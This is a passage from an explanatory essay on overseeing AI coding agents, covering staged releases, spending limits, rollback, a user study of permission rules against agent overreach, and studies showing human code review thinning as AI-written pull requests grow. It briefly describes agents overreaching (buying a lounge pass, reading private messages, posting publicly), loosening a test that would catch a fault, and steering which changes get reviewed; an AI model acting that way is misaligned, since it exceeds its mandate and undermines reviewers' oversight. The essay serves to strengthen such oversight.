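| Code that pays refunds | The shop pays too much, too little or the wrong person | Test limits and general properties, ask someone who did not prompt the agent to read the code, replay old refunds, then release it to a few customers with a daily limit | It runs constantly, and the shop can recover only some of the money. |

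Reviewers should spend more of their time on failures that people are unlikely to report, because the others will probably come to light anyway. An employee who cannot open a file complains within minutes, but one who can open too many files has no reason to. Similarly, customers report a missing refund sooner than a duplicate one.

Reviewers should reject a change when the evidence suggests it could plausibly cause a serious and permanent failure that no limit would contain. They should also reject it when nobody can explain what it is for, because they then have nothing to check it against. But rejecting a change leaves the current version running, which may be worse. If a clumsy security fix closes a hole that attackers are already using, the team may do better to approve it and clean it up the next day.

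### Between yes and no

A reviewer can often approve less than the author asked for, most simply by granting narrower permissions. For example, a script that only needs to read a database should not have a password that lets it delete records. This helps even against code written to deceive reviewers, because the protection doesn't depend on the reviewer understanding the code.

A staged release starts with a small share of users and expands if nothing goes wrong. If the refund code fails 1% of the time, a full release would cause about 100 failures a day, or 300 in three days. A release to 1% of customers would cause about three failures in the same period, with a 95% chance of at least one. If the code fails only once in 1,000 runs, the smaller release has a 74% chance of running for three days without a failure, so a first stage with no failures is little evidence against rarer faults.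 The first users should also resemble the rest. If a shop starts with its own staff, it may never test a refund to a foreign bank account. Alice can't stage a release across users because she has only one front door, but she could first switch on a new rule during a weekend when she is at home.

A run-time limit stops the artefact when it reaches a set amount, whatever it is doing. With a limit of $2,000 a day, the shop's agent could make only four refunds of $499 instead of forty. Separate software should enforce the limit so that the agent cannot raise it. The shop should set the limit above its refund total on the busiest normal day, to avoid refusing honest customers. It should also have somebody alerted when the agent reaches the limit.

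Automatic rollback software monitors a measure, such as the share of payments that fail, and restores the previous version if that measure gets worse. It can act faster than a person, but it reacts only to what it measures. The faulty function that left out a refund never crashed, so detecting it would require comparing the totals requested and paid rather than counting crashes. Rollback also cannot reverse what the code has already done, such as sending emails or paying the wrong customer. If the new version has changed how the shop stores its data, the old version may be unable to read it, so a team should test a rollback in advance.

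Some changes are too large for anyone to judge. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, describes working for days on a feature for an AI agent and producing an enormous pull request. A reviewer can send such a change back and ask for smaller ones, each with a single purpose. Separating mechanical edits, such as renaming a function in fifty files, from edits that alter behaviour makes the few lines that matter easy to find. Each smaller change should work by itself so that the team can stop after any of them.

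Small changes can be dangerous together. One change might let visitors read a course folder that contains only lecture notes, and another might move the exam answers into that folder. Each looks harmless to a reviewer who has not seen the other, so somebody should rerun the tests and any formal comparison on the combined result.

### When people choose "ask me first"

A person can also leave decisions for later by having an AI agent ask before it acts. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the person had assigned, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach. The seven included buying a $25 airport lounge pass,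 reading private messages and posting publicly that the person was travelling.

Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approve everything:** They allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- **Model review:** A language model let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules:** Before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five of the day's actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

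| | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% (96 of 238) | 46% (142 of 308) | 67% (133 of 199) |

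People who set their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

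Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until an action came up. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones.

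Before collecting the data, Yan planned to compare how much overreach each group blocked. Three other analyses were exploratory, so they suggest an explanation without testing it. They covered which rules people chose, how each action came to go ahead, and how often people approved overreach when asked. The approval rates are also hard to compare, because people who chose "never" were not asked. The blocking figures avoid this problem because they include actions that a "never" rule stopped.

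Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and this harmless action could have distorted the approval rates. Without it, the rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the gap remains. Yan also added people to the rules group later without random assignment, but excluding them gave similar results.

Overreach in this study means going beyond the task, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance the assistant offered. But before the day began, participants had said which of several actions the assistant should never take. When their rules later sent 56 such cases of overreach back to them, they approved 24. The study used no real money or messages, and people might be more careful with their own.

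People who get repeated requests may eventually approve them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Yan considers this a risk in longer use, but the experiment showed no sign of it, since the people who had to approve all 18 actions approved the smallest share of overreach. However, the session took only about 11 minutes, and fatigue may take days or weeks to develop. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

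Yan suggests showing users which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules based on their past choices. For example, the assistant could message someone the user has approved several times without asking, but ask about anyone new. If an action is reversible, the user could have a short countdown to cancel it and an undo button afterwards. The experiment did not test these ideas.

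Such rules also depend on software recognising which actions they cover. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, and the model's sorting would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. For anything serious, removing the permission from the agent's account is safer.

### More changes than people can review

Even a good review procedure fails if reviewers don't have time to follow it. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week and receives 95. If submissions rise by 23%, the team receives about 117, and its backlog grows by about 17 every week until it adds reviewers, spends less time on each change or lets some through unread.

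Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found that pull requests rose 23% after companies adopted coding agents. They analysed 300 million work events from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often and left 35% more comments, and the share of employees who review code grew by 14%. But the rates at which companies completed tasks and product features did not change significantly.

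The ten days include waiting time, so they do not measure how long anyone spent reading. The extra requests for changes could mean that the code was worse or that reviewers had become stricter. A non-significant result also does not rule out a modest gain in completed software. Chen and Stratton caution that most companies adopted agents recently and that the bottleneck could shrink if AI-written code improves, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

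Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) reach a similar conclusion from different data in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They find that more AI is a poor replacement for the human steps in producing software, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%.

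By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests on public projects merge faster on average than human ones. This need not contradict Chen and Stratton, who compared companies before and after adoption. Agents' pull requests may merge faster because agents get smaller jobs or because reviewers scrutinize their changes less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

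### One company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set engineers a goal of doubling merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. The paper's main estimate associates developers' use of AI with a factor of about 1.46.

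Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many. Reviewing changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with... | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
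| Only human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully and found nothing wrong, but approval fatigue would produce the same pattern, and nobody measured how long they spent reading. Changes took longer to merge at Chen and Stratton's companies, whereas this company kept up mostly by having people look at a smaller share of its changes.

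### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the share that merged slipped only from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, because a team that merges code which breaks its product often has to undo it. As evidence about the quality of review, it is much weaker:

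- **Somebody has to notice the fault.** A policy that gives people too much access may go unnoticed for months, especially if fewer people read the code.
- **Developers often repair a fault instead of undoing the change.** By one estimate, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones.
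- **The same share of a larger total means more faults.** By the same estimate, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before.
- **A steady rate has several explanations.** AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many reverts.

To measure how well its reviews work, a company could plant known faults in a few changes, count how many the reviewers find, and remove any they miss before release. It could also have experienced developers carefully reread a random sample of merged changes.

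### Letting some changes skip human review

He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. Some projects seem to do this informally. Among projects that merge changes without review, Agarwal et al. found that 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate varied only between 8% and 14%.

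Sorting changes by risk lets a team spend its limited review time on the riskier ones. A team with 20 hours a week to review 100 changes can spend 12 minutes on each. If 60 low-risk changes skip human review, it can spend 30 minutes on each of the other 40. A team whose reviewers approve everything after a glance is already skipping review in practice, and a written rule about which changes skip review would at least make clear which code nobody has read.

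The case against reviewing only risky changes is that somebody has to judge the risk before anyone has read the change. The type of change is a poor guide to risk. An agent can loosen the one test that would have caught a fault, yet projects reviewed changes to tests least. A one-line edit to a cloud configuration can destroy a server. If the agent writes the title and description, sorting changes by them lets the agent decide whether anyone checks its work. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, as Osmani points out, so a team that stops reading routine changes may be less able to judge the risky ones.

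A few prolific contributors may account for much of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

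Sorting is worth trying if a team can limit these dangers. The following rules are a starting point:

1. Sort changes by the files, permissions and data they affect, using software that the agent cannot edit.
2. Always send a person any change that affects money, access, deletion, personal data, tests or the sorting rules.
3. Let other changes skip human review only if they pass the automatic checks and the team can easily reverse them.
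4. Have a person read a random sample of the changes that skipped review, and tighten the rules if any of them needed a reviewer.

If the team reads 60 such changes and finds none that needed a reviewer, up to about 5% of the others might still have needed one. That error rate may be acceptable for the wording of a help page, but not for code that pays refunds.
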